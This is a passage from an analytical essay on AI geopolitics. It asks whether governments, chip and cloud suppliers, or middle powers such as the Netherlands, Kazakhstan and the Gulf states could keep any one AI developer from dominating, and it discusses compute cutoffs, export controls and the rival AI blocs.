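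China's government therefore has at least as much power over its developers as the American government does, and depends less on their goodwill. But it is no closer to being a neutral balancer, because it too wants its own side to win the contest among states. Companies would also find it harder to predict when the Party would act, and no Chinese judge is likely to do what Lin did.

### How well does a home government fit the role?

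Weight is the easiest of the six conditions for a home government to meet, but it has that weight only within its own borders. Washington could turn off Mythos overnight, but it could do nothing comparable to a model that a Chinese company runs in China. A home government is also safe from its own companies for now. Segal warns that this might change if one of them achieved superintelligence, an AI better than people in every field, which could give the company the means to attack or manipulate the state.

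The government's independence is much weaker, partly because it needs what the companies make. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon declared its maker a risk. Later, while defending that designation in court, the government was discussing using Mythos for sensitive work. The companies also influence the people who write their rules. If the report about Sacks is right, the May draft shows that one influential person's objection can change national policy in an afternoon.

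The government also lacks a clear view of which company is ahead. Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have corrected. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a flaw was serious or trivial, and the government had not shown the company written evidence. The voluntary tests under the 2 June order should improve the government's view, as long as the companies keep taking part.

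The government may not meet the condition that a balancer must not want to win. It has no company of its own in the race, but it wants an American company to beat every Chinese one, and the quickest way to achieve that may be to let the leader pull further ahead. It also fails to make the leader expect opposition. The government turned against Anthropic in February and June and made terms with it afterwards, but it did so because of criticism, military needs and a security report. A company watching these events would learn to be careful about what it says in public, but would have no reason to think that extending its lead would bring trouble.

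### The only actor that could stop a winner, or the one that picks it

There is still a strong case that only a government could stop one company from dominating. A government can forbid a merger, suspend a product, seize equipment and arrest people who disobey, and a company cannot avoid these measures by taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive and thought it was a misunderstanding, but obeyed it the same day. Even then, it repeated that it wanted the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

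A government also has a selfish reason to use this power, as Britain did in continental Europe. A company with a decisive strategic advantage would threaten its own government's authority before almost any other's. Officials would probably resist that whichever company was involved, even if they did not care about fair competition.

The weakness in this argument is that a government may act too late. It has reason to stop a company from becoming too strong to govern, but little reason to act while the company is merely the country's best and is winning contracts, paying taxes and keeping ahead of China. By the time the company's success looks dangerous, the government may depend on its models for defence, and the company may be hard to stop. Officials who cannot judge a software flaw may also fail to recognise when they need to act.

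The opposing fear is that the government would pick the winner. An official who approves customers one at a time can give one company a month's head start, and the revenue and data from that month help to train its next model. Companies would then compete for the official's favour by offering political support or concessions on surveillance or weapons. The government might also take over the leading company outright. The Defense Production Act proposal came close to demanding its services by force. A government that controlled the dominant AI would hold the advantage that a balancer is supposed to deny to everyone, and no stronger authority at home could restrain it.

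The events of 2026 show that the administration has the means to choose a winner among AI companies and few settled rules about how to use them. They do not show that it has chosen one, since it put limits on OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic and later lifted the limits on both. Courts and elections provide some protection. Lin's ruling provided some, and the Democrats who won majorities in the November elections may investigate the companies' dealings with the White House. But the Washington appeals court was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon, and a six-month lawsuit is a slow remedy for a company that has lost its lead in the meantime.

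A law of the kind Anthropic asked for would make both favouritism and balancing harder, because a government that must treat every company alike cannot favour the weaker one. Congress could get round this by requiring a longer review before release, or heavier duties to license technology, for whichever company is furthest ahead. Officials would not have to choose a company, and every company would know in advance that a larger lead would bring heavier requirements. The law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so a government that feared losing to China would be tempted to suspend it just when one company's lead was growing fastest.

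## Could the suppliers of chips and cloud computing do it?

A company that sells computing power has a simpler interest in the competition among AI developers than a government does. It sells to several developers, and if one beat all the others, that single large customer could dictate prices. It also controls the compute that every developer needs in enormous amounts to train and run frontier models. Britain drew much of its influence from trade with all sides, and the suppliers of compute seem at first sight to be in the same position.

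### The supply chain

In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) finds chokepoints and near-monopolies at every layer of the AI supply chain. A supplier's power over any one developer depends on who its customers are and how few competitors it has.

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Who buys from them | What one supplier could do to one AI developer |
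|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Chip factories | Almost nothing without hurting the rest |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Chip designers | Cut off a developer that designs its own chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Chip designers and server builders | The same, though the other two might fill the gap |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD and Amazon | Cloud companies and some developers | Delay its new chips, or put it first in the queue |
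| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and smaller firms | Developers | Refuse it more capacity, or switch off what it rents |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which factories need for the most advanced chips. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing factories would keep running, so the shortage might not affect AI developers for a year or more, and then it would affect all of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. It could single out Google by refusing to make Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), but it could not cut off OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia's chips, without also cutting off Nvidia's other customers.

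Other companies then mount the chips on substrates, the layer that connects them to a circuit board, and test them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* reports that Nvidia signed deals in October with three of the world's five largest substrate makers. It also committed $1.1 billion to reserve capacity at KYEC, which tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips. A supplier can limit its rivals' production this way without refusing to sell to anyone, because Google and Amazon cannot use the capacity that Nvidia has booked. But Nvidia's money is also paying for new capacity, so its rivals may lose less than the size of the deals suggests.

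Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, the memory that feeds data to AI chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* treats the server price increases, which start in early 2027, as a sign that even Nvidia cannot hold out against the memory makers. By late October Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion from its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that long-term memory contracts accounted for most of the latest rise in these commitments.

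Nvidia is still well ahead in chip design. Analysts measure AI chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do as many operations per second. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65 per cent of the total for the companies it covers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

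A few very large companies own most of these chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter. All five except Meta are major cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

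The suppliers with the fewest competitors are therefore the least able to choose among developers. ASML could slow the whole industry but could hardly favour any one developer. A cloud company can drop a single developer, but that developer can then try other cloud companies.

### Cutting off new chips, or switching off old ones

A chip maker can stop selling new chips to a developer, but it cannot normally take away the chips the developer already uses. How much a cutoff matters depends on how fast the developer's stock of chips is growing.

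Suppose the leading developer has 100 units of compute and its rival has 60, and both triple their compute every year. A supplier then stops all new deliveries to the leader. After t years the rival has 60 × 3^t units, and it matches the leader when 3^t = 100/60. That gives t = ln(1.667) / ln(3), or 0.465 years, about 5.6 months.

Tripling is a realistic rate for recent years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that the electrical power of OpenAI's computing fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. Because newer chips do more work per watt, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) puts worldwide growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate the rival would draw level in 5.1 months. If both developers' compute grew by only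 10 per cent a year, the rival would need more than five years. A chip maker has so much power over a developer that triples its compute each year because two thirds of the compute the developer will have in twelve months has not yet been delivered.

The calculation assumes a good deal:

- The leader has no second supplier and cannot rent compute elsewhere.
- Deliveries stop at once. If the leader goes on receiving chips that it has already ordered, each month of deliveries adds a month to the wait.
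- The rival keeps tripling and receives none of the leader's chips. If the supplier sent it all of them, it would draw level in about 2.4 months.
- Old chips neither fail nor go out of date.
- Both developers divide their compute between research and customers in the same way.
- Compute is a fair measure of strength, so the leader has no better methods that would keep it ahead with fewer chips.

A leading developer could most easily get around a supplier's limits by renting compute elsewhere. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A leader with enough money could bid for the rest. It could also move its existing chips from serving customers to research. If both developers normally give half their compute to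 research, and the leader switches all of its 100 units to research, the rival needs about 13 months to match the leader's research compute. The leader could not do this for long, because it would lose its revenue from customers.

A supplier would also have to restart deliveries at the right moment. If the leader received no new chips for a full year, it would still have 100 units, but the rival would have 180. The gap would then be proportionally wider than the old one, and the supplier would have to start withholding chips from the company it had just helped.

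Cloud companies can take away computing power that a developer already uses. If the leader has 100 units, 40 of them rented from one cloud company, and its rival has 60, the cloud company could end the leader's service and leave both with 60 the same day. It could also transfer 20 units from the leader to the rival, so that both have 80. Such a transfer is the closest thing in AI to Britain moving its army from one side to the other, because the cloud company still owns the machines and can move them back.

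A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly, as Amazon did when it stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021. Amazon accused Parler of failing to remove violent posts after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler went offline within two days, a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and the site took about five weeks to return with another host. A frontier developer would find it much harder to replace a large cluster of chips. But Amazon relied on Parler's breach of its terms, and having the best model wouldn't breach an ordinary cloud contract.

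The method also works only on developers that rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic do, but Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta's laboratory mostly use their parent companies' computers. A cloud company that tried to restrain whichever developer led could therefore do little about Google, and might give it the lead by restraining its rivals.

### How suppliers have behaved in a shortage

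Nvidia cannot make as many chips as its customers want, so it has to decide who waits. In August, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling next year, but that it expected limited supply to hold its growth to about 70 per cent.

Chinese developers have waited longest. In November, The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others had ordered about 6 million of one Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, worth about $70 billion. They expected to receive some tens of thousands within four months. In *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, Stockton writes that export rules do not stop Nvidia from sending this chip to China and attributes the delay to a production shortage. Nvidia may deliver 700,000 by the end of 2027,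 about an eighth of the orders.

A balancer would have sent leading AI chips to China first, but Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of them at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. The count excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch does not think smuggling could close much of the gap. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) quotes Huang as saying that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". He was defending his wish to sell more to China, so he may have been telling senators what they wanted to hear, but the deliveries fit what he told them.

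Refusing a customer has also weakened the suppliers that did it. In 2020, after the United States changed its export rules, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei. Huawei's phone business shrank sharply, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Epoch AI estimates that after American controls halted Nvidia's exports of its H20 chip, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Each refusal gave the customer a stronger reason to find a supplier that could not refuse it, and gave the Chinese chip industry a guaranteed buyer.

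Nvidia has come closest to balancing in its treatment of cloud companies. The biggest ones are its largest customers, but they also design chips to replace Nvidia's. Nvidia has invested in smaller ones, including CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe, and has sold them large numbers of chips. In the quarter to October, its data-centre sales to customers other than the biggest cloud companies rose by 195 per cent from a year earlier, against 71 per cent for the biggest, according to Tom's Hardware. Those other customers include industrial firms as well as cloud companies, but the figures are consistent with Nvidia dividing its supply to avoid depending on its largest customers.

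The policy had not reduced the concentration of compute by the end of 2025, since the five biggest owners' share had grown over the previous two years. It also did not favour the weaker developers, as CoreWeave became one of the main suppliers of OpenAI, which probably had more compute than anybody else. Nvidia has an obvious reason to keep the supply of compute open to more companies, but not to keep developers evenly matched.

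Developers with spare compute have not used it to hold back rivals ahead of them either. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, probably had the least compute of the five large American developers at the end of 2025. Its parent, SpaceX, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Both already had at least as many chips as SpaceXAI, but SpaceX preferred the rental income to withholding capacity from them.

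### Suppliers as investors and competitors

Companies throughout the supply chain own stakes in AI developers. Nvidia's stakes in private companies almost tripled in value between January and November, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia's stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*. These companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the younger developers Thinking Machines and Reflection. For the six months to July, Nvidia (2026) reported gains of $23.7 billion on shares it held, including shares in listed companies. That was about a sixth of its pre-tax profit of $141.4 billion.

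Nvidia's largest commitment is to OpenAI. In August, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio, where an OpenAI affiliate will be the tenant. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) sets out the terms from Nvidia's filing. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia must generally cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the landlord, SB Energy, recovers by reletting or selling the site. Nvidia could also take over the lease or have SB Energy look for another tenant. OpenAI must repay anything Nvidia pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The first capacity should open in 2028, and each guarantee can last up to twenty years from the start of its lease.

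In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI computing equipment at the site. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* reports that Huang expects OpenAI to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia's computing capacity through 2030. Nvidia therefore has more reasons to be loyal to OpenAI than Sweden had to be loyal to France under French subsidies. If Nvidia withheld equipment from OpenAI, it would lose sales and some of the value of its shares. It might also have to pay the landlord if OpenAI went bankrupt.

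Nvidia's investments in several competing developers make it less partial than an investor in one. It gains if either OpenAI or Anthropic wins, and it would lose something if either collapsed. But its commitments are very uneven. The guarantee to OpenAI alone is larger than the value of all Nvidia's private stakes. Nvidia (2025) announced plans in November to supply at least 10 gigawatts of systems to OpenAI and an initial 1 gigawatt to Anthropic. Owning a share in every developer also gives an investor no reason to keep them evenly matched, because a large stake in one winner could be worth more than small stakes in several survivors.

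The big cloud companies are even more deeply involved. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company. Microsoft also sells OpenAI cloud services while building its own models. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

Google's position is the most unusual, because it designs AI chips, rents them to developers, owns part of one of those developers and competes with all of them through DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that chips Anthropic rents from Google are not available to DeepMind. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. Anthropic had about 1.2 million from all its suppliers, less than either DeepMind or OpenAI. Google was therefore helping a weaker rival to keep competing, and giving up chips that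 its own researchers could have used.

A balancer would behave this way, but Google has ordinary business reasons to do so. Anthropic pays it rent, and Google gains when Anthropic succeeds. Google also wants DeepMind to win, so Anthropic cannot count on its help if Anthropic starts to pull ahead. Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it rents from several companies and, Epoch AI reports, planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Google can refuse to sell Anthropic more chips, but it cannot switch off chips that Anthropic owns.

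Nvidia is also becoming something of a developer. It publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish such models, for $12.9 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected closing date. Nvidia would then both supply the chips on which its competitors train their models and own a site where they release them. Nemotron is no threat to the leading models, and Nvidia profits when people run anyone's open models on its chips, so it has more to gain from keeping Hugging Face open than from favouring Nemotron there. Smaller developers would still depend on one company for both chips and a place to publish, which they now get from separate companies.

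### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

Another proposal would not require cloud companies to choose sides. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that the companies could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A cloud company would protect the models on its machines from theft and keep records of large customers. It would also check those customers' identities, measure how much compute they used and broadly classify their work as training or something else. In some cases it would enforce the rules by denying service.

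The American government was already moving in this direction under President Biden. His October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the rule was final. A separate Biden rule on chip exports would have imposed security and reporting conditions on large data centres abroad. The Trump administration withdrew those restrictions in May 2025, to the relief of Nvidia and other exporters.

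When the US government became worried about powerful models again in 2026, it dealt directly with the developers. Neither the June orders nor the September accord gave the cloud companies the role that Heim and colleagues had described.

The proposal would have helped any balancer that needed to know who was ahead. Outsiders now have to estimate a developer's compute from power use, spending and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its range for OpenAI lies almost entirely within that. A supplier using these estimates could not tell which of the two had more compute, and so which to restrict. Cloud records would show how much compute developers rent, but Google would be reporting on its own lab. Other proposals would build the checks into the chips, so that they would work no matter who owned the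 machines.

An intermediary must also be trustworthy. American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in mid-November over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese spy. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026), he has denied knowing of any diversion and says Nvidia complied with the export laws. The episode has not shown that Nvidia did anything illegal, but it shows how little a chip maker may know about where its products end up.

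### Would a supplier choose to hold the balance?

Suppliers have a selfish reason to prevent one developer from winning outright, as English ministers had when they defended the balance of Europe. Nvidia keeps about 75 per cent of its revenue after production costs, and it can charge so much because many buyers compete for too few chips. A single dominant developer would face no competing bids and could demand lower prices or design its own chips. In August, Nvidia quoted Huang as welcoming a change that is good for its business. One laboratory had driven the construction boom a year earlier, and now several were growing in parallel.

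But a supplier needs several customers, and they do not have to be evenly matched. If three developers' strengths are 52, 33 and 15, the leader is stronger than the other two combined and a balancer has already lost, but a chip maker still has three customers bidding for its products. It would see the danger in its accounts only when the smaller two stopped placing orders, and by then the leader would account for most of its income.

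The biggest buyers are also trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers have supplied about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all have programmes to design their own chips, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design chips with Broadcom, an American chip company. They still depend on Nvidia for now. Their own chips also need TSMC's factories and the three memory makers, so they would still depend on other suppliers, but those suppliers are less involved in the competition among AI developers and less able to target one of them. A chip maker that used its influence to hold back a leading developer would speed up this work and lose that influence sooner.

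Export controls are the clearest limit on the suppliers' freedom. The suppliers cannot support a Chinese developer against an American one beyond what Washington permits, and on 16 November Washington announced further curbs. AFP's *US House committees to quiz Nvidia ex-CEO Jensen Huang Dec 1* reports that the next day Nvidia set up a committee to oversee its compliance. Later that month Nvidia reinstated Huang, after Trump intervened to say that officials did not see him as a security risk. A company whose choice of chief executive depends on the president's good opinion is unlikely to change sides in a contest between the United States and China. Other governments may have their own preferences about whom ASML, TSMC and the memory makers supply, but the power to enforce them would belong to those governments, not the companies.

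Suppliers have more freedom to choose among American developers, and competition law would become the main obstacle. A dominant chip maker that refused to supply a customer because the customer was too successful would risk a lawsuit, and several suppliers that agreed to do so together would look like an illegal boycott. A supplier could avoid these problems by supplying everyone but quietly moving the weaker developers nearer the front of the queue. Chips are so scarce that this might change the order of the developers within a year. But the supplier would have to put the customer with the most money behind others every quarter, for an outcome its shareholders had not asked for.

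## Could middle powers swing between the United States and China?

A government can refuse an export licence on foreign policy grounds, whereas a chip maker that refuses a customer for being too successful may face legal action. Outside the United States, the governments with the most important licences to refuse in the chip supply chain are those of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. These countries are middle powers, meaning that they have real economic or technical weight but host no leading frontier developer. Britain, Germany, India and the richer Gulf states are also middle powers. Middle powers are outside the race between the United States and China, have little prospect of winning it, and sell things that both countries want. In these respects, they start out more like the Britain of 1701 than any company does.

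### A plan that rests on a threat

In 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published the strongest plan for using that position. Its author, who lives in Britain, expects American companies to build superintelligence under American law, after which the United States might produce 99 per cent of the world's output. But China could still get there first, so for now the United States needs the countries that help to make its chips. The author argues that these countries should support it and insist in return on lasting access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. The author advises them not to train their own frontier models, because they could hardly catch up.

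In the plan's first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving fastest. A second stage, in case the first fails, would have the United States build AI that refuses to help any state crush the others. The table lists the main steps of the first stage and the main difficulty with each.

| What a middle power would do | How this protects its access | What could defeat it |
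|---|---|---|
| Host data centres for frontier developers | Developers get sites and a stronger hand against their own government, and promise access in return | An American order can switch off the models that run there |
| Use a great deal of AI | Developers lose more money if they cut the country off | The country loses more too |
| Buy shares in the developers | It can ask for guarantees of access in return for its money | An export order overrides any such guarantee |
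| Support American foreign policy | Washington wants its friends to be strong | A friend that never refuses anything has little to bargain with |
| Build a relationship with China | The country has somewhere else to go | Washington may retaliate, and China may offer too little |

Data centres, heavy use and shareholdings give the companies reasons to keep serving foreigners, but in June the American government shut foreigners out of Anthropic's best models. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that jurisdiction is the real chokepoint, because a government with legal authority over a model's owner has authority over the model wherever it runs. Companies with large foreign customers might lobby harder against the next order, but they would still have to obey it.

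One argument for seeking access to AI is that it might be enough by itself to keep middle powers rich. AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands. If AI companies capture only a small part of that value, as makers of general-purpose technologies often have, and most of the factories and expertise are outside the United States, then much of the gain goes to countries that buy AI rather than develop it. By the same reasoning, losing access would be a disaster for those countries.

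A request for access to AI has little force unless the country making it can go elsewhere, and the author sees China as the only alternative to the United States. On this view, middle powers should build a relationship with China and be willing to change sides if the United States denies them the AI their security requires. Ultimately, this means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States.

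A threat to change sides is believable when the country would gain by carrying it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip-supplying country values American protection and trade at 30 and access to China's best models at 20. If Washington refuses it frontier AI, the country has lost the American models whether or not it changes sides. By changing sides it would gain 20 and lose 30, so an American official could safely ignore the threat. If the Chinese offer were worth 40, the country would gain by switching, and the official would have to take the threat seriously.

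The official does not need to be certain, however. Suppose that sharing models would do the United States 10 units of harm, through leaks and a smaller advantage, and that losing the country's exports would do 50. Sharing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a switch is above 10 in 50, or one in five. A country might therefore get its way with a threat that it would probably not carry out. For now, though, a Dutch or Japanese threat to supply China with the best chipmaking machines would fail, because everybody knows that neither country would ever carry it out.

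The author concedes that the idea is "pretty far outside the Overton window", the range of policies that politicians can discuss without ruining themselves, but hopes that opinion will move quickly once governments understand what powerful AI means for their security. Even then, a deal trading chips for access might not last, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need its allies' chips. For that stage, the author suggests kill switches that would let the allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. It is hard to imagine a president agreeing to that, or an ally asking for it, while the alliance still worked.

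### Where leverage would be worth most

The value of a place in the supply chain depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by what they call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. This gives four worlds. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. In the other three (Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, and Tiered Access), progress is slower, the gap is smaller, or both.

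They think that supply-chain chokepoints would be useful to middle powers in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI most threatens their standing. Of the four worlds, Chokepoint World fits that description best. In it, one company or a few build systems that nobody else can copy. The leaders find a way to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. The gap between American and Chinese systems then grows quickly, and Washington is able to ration the best models and has reason to. Some allied government agencies might get them, while the public would get very little. A country that supplies something essential would at least have something to trade for access. If the gap were small, a country without the best model could use the next best, and would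 need leverage much less.

But the threat to turn to China is less credible in Chokepoint World, because China's models fall further behind and its offer loses value just when American access matters most. In the example above, the Chinese offer might drop from 20 to 5. The supplier could still hurt the United States by withholding chips, possibly more than before, because computing power drives progress in that world. But it would also hurt itself, and get little from Beijing in return. Threats that would harm the country making them can work, and nuclear deterrence depends on them. But the adversary must believe that a government will punish a broken promise even if its own people suffer greatly. That is a lot to expect of elected coalitions that change every few years.

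China may also turn out to be an unreliable second supplier. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that Beijing has been considering limits on overseas access to some advanced Chinese models, for its own security reasons. Many other Chinese models are free to download, so countries can use them without changing sides. A country that sided with China would gain access to any models China withholds from others, plus any chips it can spare.

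The two sides can also act against each other at very different speeds. Washington can cut off access to a model in an evening. A Dutch ban on exporting ASML's machines would take a year or more to affect AI developers. A halt at TSMC would hurt them within months, but Taiwan has the least reason of any supplier to turn to China, which claims the island as its own territory. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* goes further, arguing that if progress continues or accelerates, every country without its own frontier AI will have almost no economic or political leverage.

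### The two AI blocs

So far governments have hedged much more than they have threatened. The United States and China have each set up a group, and the groups overlap in one place.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in late June after France initially objected. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. It offers members cheap, open Chinese technology and a say in global rules for AI.

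Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* names Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and became a founder of the Chinese organisation in Shanghai three weeks later. It has 21 million people, large mineral reserves and cheap electricity for data centres. According to Business Standard, its government signed a deal this year involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said everyone was hedging but described her country's position as very precarious.

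In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race With China* (2026) reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries and regions that had signed a looser American statement on AI cooperation in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, describing Pax Silica as a commitment that members could not combine with "duplicative initiatives". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter, or whether it had already done so. By October the department was saying much the same in public, but Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups.

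The draft does not mention China by name. Brookings points out that the phrase about duplicative initiatives is broad enough to cover a purely Japanese, Korean and European project. A government reading it would have to ask whether Washington objects to close ties with Beijing or to any independence. If Washington treats AI mainly as a military asset, it has a strong reason to demand exclusivity. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a power that sees AI this way will guard its best systems closely, because anything it shares with a third country may reach its rival.

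Other governments are also trying to keep both options open. Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined the Chinese organisation, and Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, wants to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Singapore, where Anthropic is opening an office, is considering joining the Chinese organisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such places swing countries. He thinks they have some influence because Beijing has to court partners for a new coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies.

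Uncommitted middle powers have limited influence over the AI race itself. Some can offer minerals and cheap power, but other countries sell these too, so a supplier such as Kazakhstan is unlikely to determine who builds the best model. The countries that could affect the outcome, those that make chips and the machines used to produce them, have mostly taken a side already.

### The Gulf states and the chip suppliers

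The Gulf monarchies have more room to swing than most middle powers, because they have money that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Their sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September its AI company Humain presented a platform built on an open Chinese model. The United Arab Emirates has leaned further towards the United States, and Chatham House, the London think tank, observes that its investments help reinforce American global dominance. A country holding the balance would instead act to limit that dominance.

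Data centres in the Gulf also expose their hosts to attack. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates during this year's war between Iran and the United States, the first confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The sea allowed Britain to watch a continental war from a distance, but a state that hosts one side's data centres may be attacked before it has chosen a side.

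The countries in the chip supply chain have acted as American allies for years. After American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced equipment. China has found ways to retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. Supplier countries can expect punishment from China if they side with the United States, and probably from the United States if they side with China.

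The United States is also trying to reduce its dependence on these suppliers. TSMC promised in March 2025 to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and each advanced factory it opens there reduces the share of chip supply that Taiwan could withhold in a dispute. Japan gives the United States little cause for concern on security, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Business Standard that Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". It can use them without threatening anyone or asking for American permission.

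### What swing states have achieved

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) is a systematic attempt to find out what countries gain from this sort of manoeuvre. It defines a technological swing state as a middle power that has technical capacity and room to choose its partners, but cannot impose rules on others. It studies three such states, South Korea, Singapore and India, using process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how an outcome came about. The paper uses the language of network theory, describing states as points connected by trade, data and institutions, but Tran acknowledges that the study measures nothing.

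The theory starts from the premises that even developers cannot fully explain what their AI models do, and that each great power has reasons to hide its systems from the other. So authority moves to whoever runs the certificates, audits and disclosure rules that stand in for transparency. A technically able country on reasonable terms with both powers can supply these and act as a go-between, since the two cannot check each other's systems.

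South Korea tried to put off choosing between the two countries. In 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China, while it relied on the United States for defence. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, the Korean government obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they let the companies delay decisions worth billions until they knew how the rivalry would develop.

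Singapore chose different partners for different tasks. It has a dense network of undersea cables and data centres, and in 2019 it published a model framework for governing AI that industry groups then adopted. Because its strengths are in software and standards, it can leave a partnership more easily than a country that has built chip factories for one. India used its role as host of the 2023 G20 summit to bring development and inclusion into a debate that had been mostly about security, and similar language has since appeared in other negotiations.

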